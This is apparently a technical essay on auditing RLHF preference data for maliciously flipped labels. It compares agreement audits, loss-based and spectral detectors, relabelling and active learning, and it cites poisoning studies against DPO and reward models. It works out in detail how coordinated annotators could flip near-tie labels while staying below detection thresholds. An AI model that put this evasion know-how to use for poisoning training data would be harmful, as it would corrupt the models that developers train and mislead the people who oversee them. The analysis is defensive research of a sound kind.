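An auditor can look for flips that all push in one direction, such as toward longer answers, by counting how often the longer answer won. If honest annotators choose the longer answer half the time, its number of wins in n labels has a standard deviation of √n/2.

| Labels examined | Flips toward length that stay within two standard deviations | Share of labels | Reward gap they would create |
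|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 7% | 0.28 |
| 20,000 | 141 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The last column is the best-fitting gap between longer and shorter answers if nothing else predicts the winner. One annotator with 200 labels can noticeably favour longer answers without standing out, but a preference that strong across a large dataset cannot pass as chance. If 100 accounts each flip 14 of their 200 labels, no single account looks unusual, but the 1,400 flips together amount to almost 20 standard deviations. To stay hidden in the full dataset, an attacker has to keep the effect to about a tenth of that size.

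With 20,000 labels, the auditor's main problem is knowing how often honest annotators choose the longer answer, because a small error in that rate can look like an attack. If the honest rate is 51 percent and she assumes 50, she will find about 200 more votes for the longer answer than she expected, or 2.8 standard deviations, even if nobody tampered with the labels. Measuring the rate to within 0.7 points would take roughly another 20,000 labels from people she already trusts. Those people would also have to resemble her other annotators and judge similar pairs.

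A campaign is even harder to detect when it promotes something honest annotators usually favour anyway. Jagabathula and colleagues proved a version of this, showing that workers who give every task the same label are harder to tell from honest ones the more often that label is correct.

Pooling linked accounts strengthens an agreement count in the same way. Suppose 20 accounts each have the 100-label record above and reverse their 30 near-ties. Each account's agreement count is less than one standard deviation below the honest average. Pooled, the accounts match the popular answer on about 270 of their 600 near-ties, where honest annotators would match on 330. This shortfall is nearly five standard deviations, provided the auditor knows which answers are popular. The accounts need to be linked by good evidence, though, because employees of one annotation company may share a network, a training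 course and a manager's advice about long answers. Pooling their labels could make honest habits look like a conspiracy.

Without outside information, an auditor could look for accounts that agree with each other too often. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing* identifies malicious workers in essentially this way, since they tend to agree with each other on most tasks, while unskilled workers answer arbitrarily. On near-ties, two attackers who both choose the shorter answer agree every time, while two honest annotators agree about half the time. However, accounts can only be compared on pairs they have both labelled. If 300 annotators label 10,000 pairs and each pair gets three labels, any two annotators share less than one pair on average, so the developer would have to assign overlapping work on purpose. Even then, a shared taste could explain the agreement.

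### Asking for reasons

Annotators can also explain their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations in *VariErr NLI* to separate mistakes from legitimate differences of opinion. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements by whether the second statement followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. They wrote a one-sentence reason for every label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, the same annotators reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and marked whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

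In one item, annotators read that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and judged whether it followed that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator who had thought it did rejected her own reason on review, and the other three rejected it too. Another annotator had written that the statements contradicted each other because the text gave a price in cents. She also rejected her own reason, although two colleagues found it convincing.

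Annotators stood by 89 percent of their reasons. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers dropped labels rejected by the annotators who had given them, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. Some of the disagreement was therefore error, but much of it remained after annotators reviewed their own labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical framework to the same data, estimating separately how difficult each item is and how individual annotators consistently differ.

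This method works because people who make honest mistakes are willing to correct them. An attacker would approve her own label again, and on a near-tie her colleagues might well accept her reason, since good reasons exist for both answers. She may find it harder to keep hundreds of reasons consistent, but honest people are inconsistent too. Explanations also take a lot of time. Each of the four annotators spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, or five minutes per item.

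### Whom strict filters remove

An auditor with weak evidence might remove the annotators who agree least with the others. Suppose 10 of 1,000 annotators are attackers who reverse their labels on near-ties, everyone has the 100-label record, and the auditor dismisses everyone who matches the majority 73 times or fewer. She will dismiss about 54 people, two of them attackers.

Honest annotators with unusual tastes are the most likely to fail this check. Suppose an annotator belongs to a group that prefers the less popular answer on 20 of the 70 clear pairs. If she chooses that answer nine times in ten on those pairs and otherwise judges like everyone else, she matches the majority about 63.5 times. The attacker matches it 76.5 times, so any cutoff that removes the attacker will almost certainly remove her too.

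Fleisig and colleagues measured this problem on two datasets that still included known spammers. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 items, and in the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work. The researchers ranked annotators by CrowdTruth, by average Cohen's kappa, and by MACE, a model in the Dawid–Skene tradition that estimates how often each annotator spams. They then removed the lowest-ranked people step by step. In the survey, no cutoff classified annotators more accurately than treating everyone as honest. On the safety ratings, kappa and MACE beat that baseline, and worked best when the researchers removed only the bottom 2 to 4 percent. When they removed more than about 5 percent, the average labels moved away from those of the honest annotators.

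Most of the spammers labelled much like everyone else. Those who stood out tended to give the same answer repeatedly, whereas CrowdTruth and kappa work best against random clicking. Someone who always gives the most common rating agrees with many people. In comparisons with a balanced answer order, always clicking the left-hand answer would not raise agreement in this way, but always choosing the longer answer would if most people like long answers. The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only two datasets and that earlier quality checks, which may have been wrong, identified the "known" spammers. Neither dataset consists of preference comparisons.

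In *LC-Score*, Tardy, Roze and Poupet (2023) tested whether removing the workers with the lowest agreement made comparison data more reliable. They asked 26 crowdworkers to rank French news articles, three at a time, by how easy they were to understand. They expected people to split evenly on articles of similar difficulty and regarded those splits as useful because they show that two articles are close. To measure reliability, they repeatedly divided the annotations in half at random and checked whether the halves gave similar scores. Removing the low-agreement workers did not improve reliability at any cutoff.

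A developer can protect minority annotators better if she knows who they are. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE so that each item has a separate true answer for each group of annotators, and judges people by their own group's answer. In a test on simulated annotators, 80 percent from a majority group and 20 percent from a minority, its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE. Methods that inferred a single answer per item got worse at recovering the minority's view as the groups disagreed more often.

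The model requires each annotator's group as input, so if enough hired annotators claimed the same background, their coordinated labels would look like that group's opinion. The researchers mention grouping people by their behaviour instead, but that might give the coordinated annotators a group of their own.

Some auditors may prefer to filter annotators by how consistent they are with themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 18.6 percent of prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by theme and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. The ratings came from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset built to capture disagreement about how harmful prompts are, with only English prompts and US annotators. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts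 about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale, so removing the other half also makes the data stricter. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious prompts within a theme can look inconsistent by this measure.

In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from using different people, and the new verdicts are not necessarily better. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

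They also recommend checking annotators' consistency by showing them 5 to 8 percent of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, which adds $250 to a $5,000 project in their example. This can expose people who click at random, but on near-ties, unsure honest annotators contradict themselves about as often as random clickers do. An attacker who always chooses the shorter answer never contradicts herself, so a developer who dismissed the least consistent annotators would keep her.

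## Finding flipped labels as outliers

An agreement audit requires knowing who gave each label and having enough labels from each person to assess them. Outlier detection requires neither, because it tests labels one at a time. An auditor can therefore use it on an anonymous dataset or against a campaign spread over hundreds of accounts. If the third premise is right, outlier detection should miss flips on near-ties for the same reason that agreement audits do.

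### Removing labels with a high loss

The simplest detector uses each label's loss, −ln P, which training minimises and which is high when the reward model gives the label a low probability P. The auditor trains a reward model on all the labels, deletes those with the highest loss and trains a new model on the rest.

Suppose the reward model has learned the correct preference probability for every pair. On the clear pair (p = 0.90), a label for the more popular answer has a loss of −ln 0.90, or 0.11, while a reversed label has a much higher loss of −ln 0.10, or 2.30. On the near-tie (p = 0.55), the losses are 0.60 and 0.80. A threshold of 0.7 would catch the reversed label, but it would also flag the labels of the 45 in 100 honest annotators who chose the same answer. The difference between the two losses is always ln(p/(1−p)), which is the reward gap, so it shrinks to zero as p approaches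 0.5.

A high loss doesn't prove malice on a clear pair either, because an honest minority vote has the same loss as a flipped label, 2.30. Take a dataset of 10,000 labels, one per pair, with 3,000 near-ties and 7,000 clear pairs. Honest annotators will cast about 700 minority votes on the clear pairs. An attacker then reverses 100 labels that favoured the popular answer, and the auditor deletes the 150 labels with the highest loss.

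If the flips are on clear pairs, 800 labels tie for the highest loss, and the 150 she deletes will include about 19 of the attacker's. If the flips are on near-ties, all 150 labels she deletes are honest minority votes. To remove all the flipped near-ties, she would have to delete about 2,150 labels, of which 2,050 are honest.

The method works much better on pairs that almost nobody disputes. If p were 0.99 on the 7,000 clear pairs, honest annotators would cast only about 70 minority votes there, and deleting 150 labels would remove about 88 of 100 flips.

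Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen flipped label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5. Suppose all pairs have the same p and the attacker reverses labels whichever answer they favour. A flipped label then favours the less popular answer with probability p, and an honest label does so with probability 1 − p. Ranking by loss has an AUROC of

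p² + ½ × 2p(1 − p) = p

which is 0.90 on clear pairs and 0.55 on near-ties.

A better detector can't overcome this with one label per pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) proves that if a label is as likely to be reversed as not, the best possible test misjudges it with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), even when the auditor knows the exact reward gap. That probability equals 1 − p, so it is 10 percent on the clear pair and 45 percent on the near-tie. The paper also proves that finding every flip among n pairs requires reward gaps on the order of ln n. For 30,000 pairs, ln n is about 10.3, and at that gap an honest annotator would choose the less popular answer about once in 30,000 votes.

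### Queues for relabelling

A developer can pay people to judge suspicious examples again instead of deleting their labels. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tried this on four language tasks with a budget of 12,000 labels. They collected one label for each of 10,000 examples, trained a model, and spent the other 2,000 labels on two more opinions for each of 1,000 suspicious examples. They measured the loss when the model stopped improving on separate data, because a model that trains for too long memorises the wrong labels and their loss falls.

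Picking the examples with the highest loss worked best overall of their four selection methods, but the gains were small. Averaged over three models, the score for recognising offensive language was 81.6, compared with 81.5 when they spent the whole budget on single labels.

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, rank examples by a score that also takes ambiguity into account:

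score = cross-entropy between the labels and the model's prediction − entropy of the prediction

When an example has one label, the cross-entropy is that label's loss. If the model's predicted probability p is correct, the average loss of honest labels is the entropy, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is highest when p = 0.5.

| | Near-tie | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Loss of a label for the more popular answer | 0.60 | 0.11 |
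| Loss of a label for the less popular answer | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| Score of a label for the more popular answer | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Score of a label for the less popular answer | 0.11 | 1.98 |

For a label favouring the less popular answer, the score simplifies to p times the reward gap. A reversed label on the clear pair therefore scores about 18 times as high as one on the near-tie. Among labels that differ from the model's prediction, those on near-ties score lowest.

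Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately put ambiguous images late in the review queue, because those images take more opinions to settle and they wanted to correct as many labels as possible with a fixed budget. In simulations on photographs and chest X-rays, a basic version of their queue reached 90 percent correct labels with 2.5 to 3 times fewer new labels than random selection. This order makes sense for a developer who is fixing honest mistakes, but reviewers would reach an attacker's flips on near-ties only after all the other suspicious labels.

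Reviewing flipped near-tie labels wouldn't help much even if the queue reached them. In this method, new annotators judge an example until one label has a majority, counting the original, which takes at most two new labels when there are two possible answers. A flipped label is overturned only if both new annotators choose the more popular answer. If each does so with probability p, this happens with probability p².

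| | Near-tie | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that review corrects a reversed label | 30% | 81% |
| Average number of new labels per review | 1.55 | 1.9 |
| New labels per correction | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Honest reviewers would uphold the reversed label on the near-tie 70 percent of the time. A developer worried about a campaign might do better to replace the labels on a random set of near-ties with one new label each from people she trusts. This would remove the campaign's influence from those pairs without identifying any false labels, but she would also pay to replace many honest ones.

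### Detectors that learn from the flips

The calculations so far assume that the reward model gives the true preference probabilities. In practice, the auditor usually trains it on the same labels she wants to check, including the flipped ones. In the earlier length example, honest annotators split evenly over 1,000 pairs, and an attacker's 100 flips raised the longer answer's wins from 500 to 600. A model trained on those labels gives the longer answer a 60 percent chance of winning.

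Labels for the longer answer, including all 100 false ones, now have a loss of 0.51. Labels for the shorter answer, all of them honest, have a loss of 0.92. If the auditor deletes the 150 labels with the highest loss, she removes only honest ones. The longer answer then wins 600 of the remaining 850 comparisons, and the deletion doubles the effect of the attack by raising the reward gap in that answer's favour from 0.41 to 0.88.

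Spectral methods can fail in the same way. They use embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each example. The auditor subtracts the average embedding, finds the direction in which the examples vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. She then removes the highest-scoring examples. This works when poisoned examples share a feature that is rare in clean data, such as a mark added to photographs.

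For comparisons, Wu and colleagues put the winning answer's embedding before the losing answer's, so a flip swaps the two halves. On near-ties, honest labels already come in both orders. Suppose length is the direction of greatest variation, and a label counts as +1 if the longer answer won and −1 if the shorter one did. With 500 wins each, the average is 0 and every label scores 1, flipped or not. After the attack the average is 0.2, so labels for the longer answer score 0.8², or 0.64, and labels for the shorter answer score 1.2², or 1.44. The auditor would again delete honest labels first.

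Something similar seems to have happened in an experiment with language models. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues flipped labels in an Anthropic dataset of 42,537 comparisons and trained three models with DPO. In their most effective attack, they flipped pairs on which a cleanly trained model strongly favoured the original winner. These pairs are the opposite of near-ties, and the reversed labels would have a very high loss under a clean model.

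The researchers then looked for the flips using a model trained on the poisoned data. Deleting the 10 percent of examples with the highest loss missed most of the flips. Deleting examples with a low loss caught 60 percent of the flips from this attack, which suggests that the model had learned the false labels unusually well. Neither a spectral method nor clustering examples by their gradients separated the flips from other labels.

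In many of these experiments, as in *PoisonBench*, the attacker could add a fixed phrase to the altered prompts, which annotators cannot do. Flipping 0.5 percent of the data was enough with the phrase, but without it the attacker might have to flip as much as 25 percent, which Pathmanathan and colleagues call impractical.

In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) isolated the effect of training a detector on bad labels, using images instead of preferences. The attack they studied changes 3 percent of the labels on 50,000 small photographs. A network trained on the result misclassifies images of one kind, such as dogs, whenever they carry a faint pattern. The detector counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label. They kept this test fixed and changed only the network whose embeddings determined the neighbours.

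| Network supplying the embeddings | AUROC when the attack targets dogs and cats |
|---|---|
| Trained on the flipped labels | 0.546 |
| Public network that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| Trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The loss also did poorly when it came from the network trained on flipped labels. Its AUROC was 0.757, and finding 90 percent of the 1,500 flips would have meant deleting 29,393 correctly labelled images.

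An auditor should therefore use a model that the attacker could not have influenced, such as one trained on labels from trusted people. In the length example, this would stop her from deleting only honest labels, but it wouldn't expose the false ones, because a model that correctly gives each answer a 50 percent chance assigns every label the same loss, 0.69.

Comparing a label with its neighbours has the same limit. Suppose the auditor finds 20 similar pairs on which people prefer the same kind of answer with the same probability. On near-ties, about 11 of the 20 labels will disagree with a label favouring the less popular kind, and about 9 will disagree with a label favouring the more popular kind. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of each count, which is 2.2. On clear pairs the counts are about 18 and 2. The photographs in Dey and Islam's experiment are more like the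 clear pairs, because nearly everyone agrees about which ones show a dog.

### Four defences against targeted flips

Wu and colleagues ran the broadest test of defences against preference flips, covering language-model safety, simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations. They tried four defences: deleting high-loss labels, a spectral method, Meta-Sift and ALIBI.

Meta-Sift searches for a clean part of the dataset by repeatedly training on some examples and testing on others, on the theory that a model trained on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly. ALIBI limits how much any single label can influence the model, rather than looking for bad labels. It adds random noise to every label and then uses Bayes' rule to estimate what the label was before the noise.

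| Setting | Best attack promoting a chosen answer or outcome | Effect of the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | 100% success with 0.3% of labels flipped | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots (three tasks) | From just over 50% to about 90% with 10% flipped | ALIBI helped on two tasks; high-loss deletion and the spectral method mostly did not |
| Atari games (three games) | Nearly 50% with 5% flipped | ALIBI helped most and high-loss deletion was often comparable; the spectral method was generally ineffective |
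| Product recommendations | 100% with 5% flipped | ALIBI reduced success from 100% to about 60% with 10% flipped; the others did little |

Wu and colleagues left Meta-Sift out of the language-model test because it needs too much repeated training, and they don't single out any setting where it helped. Their high-loss defence deleted 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had flipped, but a real auditor wouldn't know how many labels the attacker had flipped.

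These failures provide little evidence about near-ties, because the attacks on language models chose pairs by how closely the losing answer resembled the target, not by how close the two answers were to each other. In the robot tasks, a simulator's score determined every clean label, so the flips had no honest disagreement to resemble, yet the defences still performed poorly.

A better explanation for the language-model result is that the flips reinforced one another. The safety dataset contains many identical answers, so an attacker can flip a whole group of comparisons that involve nearly the same text. A model trained on these flips may learn the false preference and give those labels a low loss, as in the length example. Wu and colleagues cite the repeated answers as a key reason the attack worked so well, but they don't test whether the repetition also made the detectors fail.

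They do argue that disagreement protects an attacker in another way. If the reward model predicts people's choices less accurately after an attack, the developer may blame differences of opinion. They think even a fall of more than 10 percentage points need not make the data look untrustworthy. The study didn't test how developers would react, and one who knows how accurate her models usually are would probably investigate such a fall.

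This excuse would rarely be needed for near-ties. If 30 percent of pairs were near-ties and 70 percent were clear, as in the agreement audit, an attack that reversed a perfect model's prediction on every near-tie would lower the model's accuracy only from 79.5 to 76.5 percent.

Wu and colleagues recommend collecting several labels for each pair and using the majority, but this method is also less effective on near-ties. If one of three annotators is malicious, her vote decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree. That happens on 49.5 percent of near-ties and 18 percent of clear pairs.

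### Votes among reward models and automatic correction

Another approach is to train several reward models and compare their scores. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024; not the RankPoison team) trained ten models on Anthropic's data, changing only the order of the examples. For each pair, they subtracted the losing answer's score from the winner's and averaged the difference over the ten models.

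The average was negative for about 25 percent of the pairs, which means the models rated the answer the annotator had rejected higher than the one the annotator chose. The researchers treated these pairs as possible errors and pairs near zero as ambiguous. To check, they had GPT-4 label a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 16.4 percent of the 500 pairs with the lowest averages, 54.4 percent of those near zero, and 95.6 percent of the 500 with the highest.

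In one of the ambiguous pairs, the user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The preferred answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The average difference between the models' scores for the two answers was 0.0027, which implies that annotators would split almost exactly evenly. Nobody could tell from the text whether the label was honest.

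The ten models also agreed closely about this pair, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.75 and 0.99 for the paper's examples of an incorrect and a strong preference. Disagreement among reward models therefore can't be used in place of disagreement among people. A vote among the models doesn't protect against an attacker either, because all ten learned from the same labels.

Wang and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 20 percent of pairs with the lowest averages. Reward models trained on the reversed labels predicted preferences better, which the researchers took as confirmation that the original labels were wrong. But GPT-4 had cleaned the validation set they used for these analyses, so the improvement partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

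Honest disagreement could also explain much of the 25 percent. The paper reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time. If annotators judge independently and have the same preference probabilities, that rate of agreement implies that at least 24.5 percent of labels favour the less popular answer, even if nobody makes a mistake or lies. A program that reversed all these labels would turn a 55–45 split into a unanimous vote.

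Automatic correction is riskier still when an attacker has already influenced the model. In the length example, reversing every label the model contradicts would change the 400 honest votes for the shorter answer into votes for the longer one. The attacker flipped 100 labels, and the correction would finish the job. (The procedure in *Secrets of RLHF* would probably spare many near-ties, because it reverses only the labels that the models contradict most strongly.)

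More recent methods correct labels during training and try to handle ambiguous pairs more carefully. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's influence among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. It relies on the margin by which the current policy favours the recorded winner. Large positive margins support the label, large negative ones support reversing it, and those near the middle are weak evidence either way.

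The method first subtracts the average margin, so "the middle" is that average rather than zero. The average is normally positive because the policy learns to agree with most labels, so a pair on which the policy has no preference falls below it and counts as mild evidence of a flip. In tests on several models and benchmarks, judges preferred the trained models' answers to those of ordinary DPO 60.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 55.5 percent for the next-best method. This is good evidence that the method produces better answers, but it doesn't show that the labels it overruled were false.

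Luo and colleagues give each label a weight, from 1 for full trust to 0 for a complete reversal. A label keeps a weight of exactly 1 if the model agrees with it or contradicts it only mildly. On near-ties, this protects honest minority votes and malicious flips equally from correction.

### Detection at different reward gaps

A direct test of the third premise would flip real preference labels on pairs with different reward gaps and measure how many of the flips a detector finds at each gap. No such experiment seems to exist outside simulations. The RankPoison study compared flips on close pairs with unrestricted flips, but it measured their effect on the chatbot rather than how easily they could be detected. The closest theoretical result is from Luo and colleagues, who proved that their method identifies flips above a certain reward gap in a simple model.

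Flipped labels can be hard to detect even when the attacker picks them at random and makes no attempt to hide them. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to pairs it scores as unreliable. The researchers flipped 20 percent of 2,000 labels at random and checked the weights after one pass through the data. Flips made up 30.1 percent of the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights and 16.9 percent of the fifth with the highest. Deleting the lowest fifth would remove about 120 of the 400 flips, along with 280 honest labels.

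The best experimental parallel comes from images. For each pair of categories, Dey and Islam counted how many images an attacker could relabel without making them stand out. They counted an image if at least half of its 20 nearest neighbours already belonged to the other category. They then ran the attack and tried to find the flips with a different test, which compares each image with the average image in each category. The detection score in the table measures how well this test found flips without flagging correct labels, and a perfect score is 1.

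| Categories in the attack | Images that could change label without standing out | Detection score | Attack success before removal | Attack success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | 0 | 0.976 | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Car to truck | 72 | 0.789 | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cat to dog | 82 | 0.786 | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dog to cat | 265 | 0.727 | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Detection got worse as the number of inconspicuous images grew, as the third premise predicts, but the attack did not deliberately choose those images. When an attacker did select dog and cat flips that would score low on this test, the test found only 1.4 percent of them. The simpler check on neighbours' labels found 58.5 percent of the same flips, so evading one detector doesn't guarantee evading another. The results cover only four pairs of categories, and only one where no inconspicuous flip was possible, so they are suggestive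 evidence about images and weaker evidence about preferences.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models can't identify the pairs on which people disagree, so repeating the experiment with preferences would require many honest labels per pair. If a model scores a near-tie as a clear preference, a malicious flip on that pair will have a high loss and the auditor may catch it, but she will also flag nearly half of the honest labels on similar pairs.

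## Why the most informative comparisons are the hardest to verify

Agreement audits and outlier detectors both work worst on near-ties. A developer might stop collecting labels on near-ties for that reason, but would then lose the labels that are, by one standard measure, the most informative.

### Two measures for one label

The informativeness of a label is how much it narrows the estimate of the pair's reward gap. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons* (2019) describes as the amount an observation tells us about an unknown parameter. In the Bradley–Terry model, a small increase in the reward gap raises the preference probability p by p(1−p) times that increase. The variance of a single label is also p(1−p). Fisher information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second:

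information = [p(1−p)]² / [p(1−p)] = p(1−p)

A label gives the most information about the gap at an exact tie. Raising the gap by 0.1 moves p by 2.5 percentage points on the near-tie and by only 0.9 points on the clear pair, so the near-tie's labels are more sensitive to the gap the developer wants to estimate. After 100 labels, the standard error of the gap is about 0.20 on the near-tie and 0.33 on the clear pair. Matching the near-tie's precision would take 275 labels on the clear pair.

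Verifiability is how much one label reveals about whether its author is honest. For an attacker who reverses every judgment, the average evidence per label is (2p−1)·ln(p/(1−p)), as derived earlier. Luo and colleagues use the identity 2p−1 = tanh(gap/2), where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. The evidence is therefore

evidence = gap × tanh(gap/2)

| Preference probability p | Reward gap | Information about the gap | Evidence about honesty (nats) |
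|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.2475 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.1875 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.09 | 1.76 |

As the gap between two responses grows, a label always provides less information and more evidence about the annotator, so the most informative comparisons are also the hardest to verify. A developer who collects 1,000 labels on near-ties gets a total information of 247.5 and 20 nats of evidence about her annotators. With the same number of labels on clear pairs, she gets a total information of 90 and 1,760 nats of evidence.

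Agreement audits have the same conflict. With the answers in balanced order, Cohen's kappa between honest annotators is (2p−1)², so the information in a label equals (1−κ)/4 and falls as agreement rises. A label can look wrong to the developer only if she could have predicted what an honest annotator would choose, and in that case an honest label tells her little.

As pairs move away from a tie, information falls slowly while evidence about whether a label was flipped grows quickly. Moving from p = 0.55 to p = 0.75 reduces the information by about a quarter and multiplies the evidence by 27. A developer who can estimate p should therefore prefer moderately close pairs to the very closest.

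In a simulation, Luo and colleagues tested their detector at the easy end of this range by flipping labels only on pairs with a gap of at least 3.5, where an honest annotator dissents at most about 3 percent of the time. The detector found 95 percent of the flips and wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of the honest labels. A label at a gap of 3.5 carries about a ninth as much information as a label on a near-tie. When they flipped labels at random in a language-model dataset, regardless of the gap, the detector found only about 30 percent of the flips and wrongly flagged 11 to 13 percent of the honest labels. Part of that drop occurred because the language model's estimates of the gap are cruder than the simulated ones.

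### Programs that choose what to label

Some developers use active learning, in which a program selects the pairs to send to annotators. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, designed such a program to identify the more popular answer in every pair. After each label, it calculates a confidence interval for every pair's reward gap. If the interval lies entirely on one side of zero, the pair is settled, however wide the interval is. If the interval includes zero, the program calculates how far the interval would have to shrink to exclude it. The program then selects the pair with the largest such distance for the next label.

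Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of error of 0.5, and another has an estimated gap of 2.2 with a margin of 1.0. If the first estimate stays the same, its margin has to shrink by more than 0.3 before the interval excludes zero. The second interval already excludes zero, so the program stops collecting comparisons for that pair even though its gap is less precisely known.

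This rule can send a large share of the labels to near-ties. In one of the paper's examples, one pair has a small gap ε and every other pair has a gap of 1. With d pairs, the program needs a number of labels that grows like d + 1/ε², compared with d/ε² for a standard method that does not use the locations of the intervals. For 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels against 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, and about half of the 200 go to the one near-tie. Zhao and Jun assume that every label is honest. If an annotator reversed her judgments, a label on the near-tie would provide only 0.005 nats of evidence against her, compared with 0.46 for a label on any other pair.

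A single label on a near-tie is weak evidence about which answer is more popular. Working out whether 55 percent of people prefer A or 55 percent prefer B is mathematically the same problem as working out whether an annotator reports her judgments or reverses them, so each label provides the same 0.020 nats in both cases. Near-ties therefore need many labels. A label on a clear pair is much stronger evidence, but the program asks about near-ties because the developer usually already knows which answer is more popular in a clear pair.

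### What a label teaches about the whole model

A reward model has to learn more than the gap between one pair of answers. It learns how much weight to give the features of an answer, so the two answers in a comparison have to differ in those features. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out that comparing an alternative with itself yields no information, although such a pair is a perfect tie.

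*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this idea to choosing pairs for reward models. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the information in a label depends on both p(1−p) and the differences between the answers' features. D-optimal design, a common rule, picks the set of pairs that makes the joint estimate of the weights as precise as possible, so it can favour a clear pair with large feature differences over a near-tie with small ones.

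The information a label gives about a single unknown number is p(1−p) times the square of how much the reward gap changes when that number rises by one. In the earlier example, annotators value warmth and brevity equally, at one point per unit. On the near-tie, answer A is warmer by 1.0 and answer B is shorter by 0.8. On the clear pair, A is warmer by 1.0 and shorter by 1.2.

The developer might want to know how much warmth and brevity matter overall. Raising both weights by one increases the gap by 0.2 on the near-tie and by 2.2 on the clear pair. She might instead want to know the balance between the two qualities. Raising the weight on warmth by one and lowering the weight on brevity by one changes the gap by 1.8 on the near-tie and by only 0.2 on the clear pair.

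| Per label | Near-tie | Clear pair |
|---|---|---|
| Information about how much both qualities matter | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Information about the balance between them | 0.80 | 0.004 |
| Evidence about honesty (nats) | 0.02 | 1.76 |

The conflict is severe for the second question but disappears for the first. To learn how much people care about warmth and brevity at all, the developer should use clear pairs, which also let her check her annotators. If the answers differ in only one quality and she can choose the size of the gap, a label is most informative about that quality's weight when gap × tanh(gap/2) = 2, which happens at a gap of 2.4, or p of about 0.92. The left side of this equation is also the evidence formula, so each label at that gap provides 2 nats of evidence about honesty.

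Learning how people trade warmth against brevity, or caution against helpfulness, requires pairs in which each response is better on one of the two qualities and people value the two advantages about equally. These pairs are near-ties, and they are also the ones whose labels an attacker would flip to change the learned trade-off.

The evidence formula also covers only an attacker who reverses every judgment. As shown earlier, a test for length is much faster at catching an attacker who always chooses the shorter answer. Each of her labels provides 0.69 nats of evidence even at an exact tie, about 35 times as much as a label on the near-tie in the table.

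Concentrating on near-ties gives the auditor a useful baseline. If p is at most 0.55 on every pair, honest annotators as a group will choose the shorter answer between 45 and 55 percent of the time, however much they like brevity in general. To use this baseline, the auditor still needs pairs that divide people, which ordinary reward models are bad at finding.

### Sending the hard pairs to people

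Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, save money by having people label only the pairs a language model finds hard. The process has several steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label.
3. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicts the label, they reverse it automatically.
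4. People label a batch of pairs starting just above that bottom section.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the pairs from the top of the ranking. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

The final reward model labels the whole dataset. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, accuracy rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels on 6 percent of the pairs. A chatbot trained on the labelled dataset beat its starting version 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent when people labelled the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

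Using fewer human labels also gives each one more influence. The dataset has about 161,000 pairs, so the 6 percent that people label is roughly 9,700. An attacker who supplied 100 labels would control 1 percent of the human labels, compared with 0.06 percent if people labelled every pair. Each of those labels would count four times in training and help determine the labels on all 161,000 pairs. The method treats human labels as correct, so its checks target the language model's mistakes.

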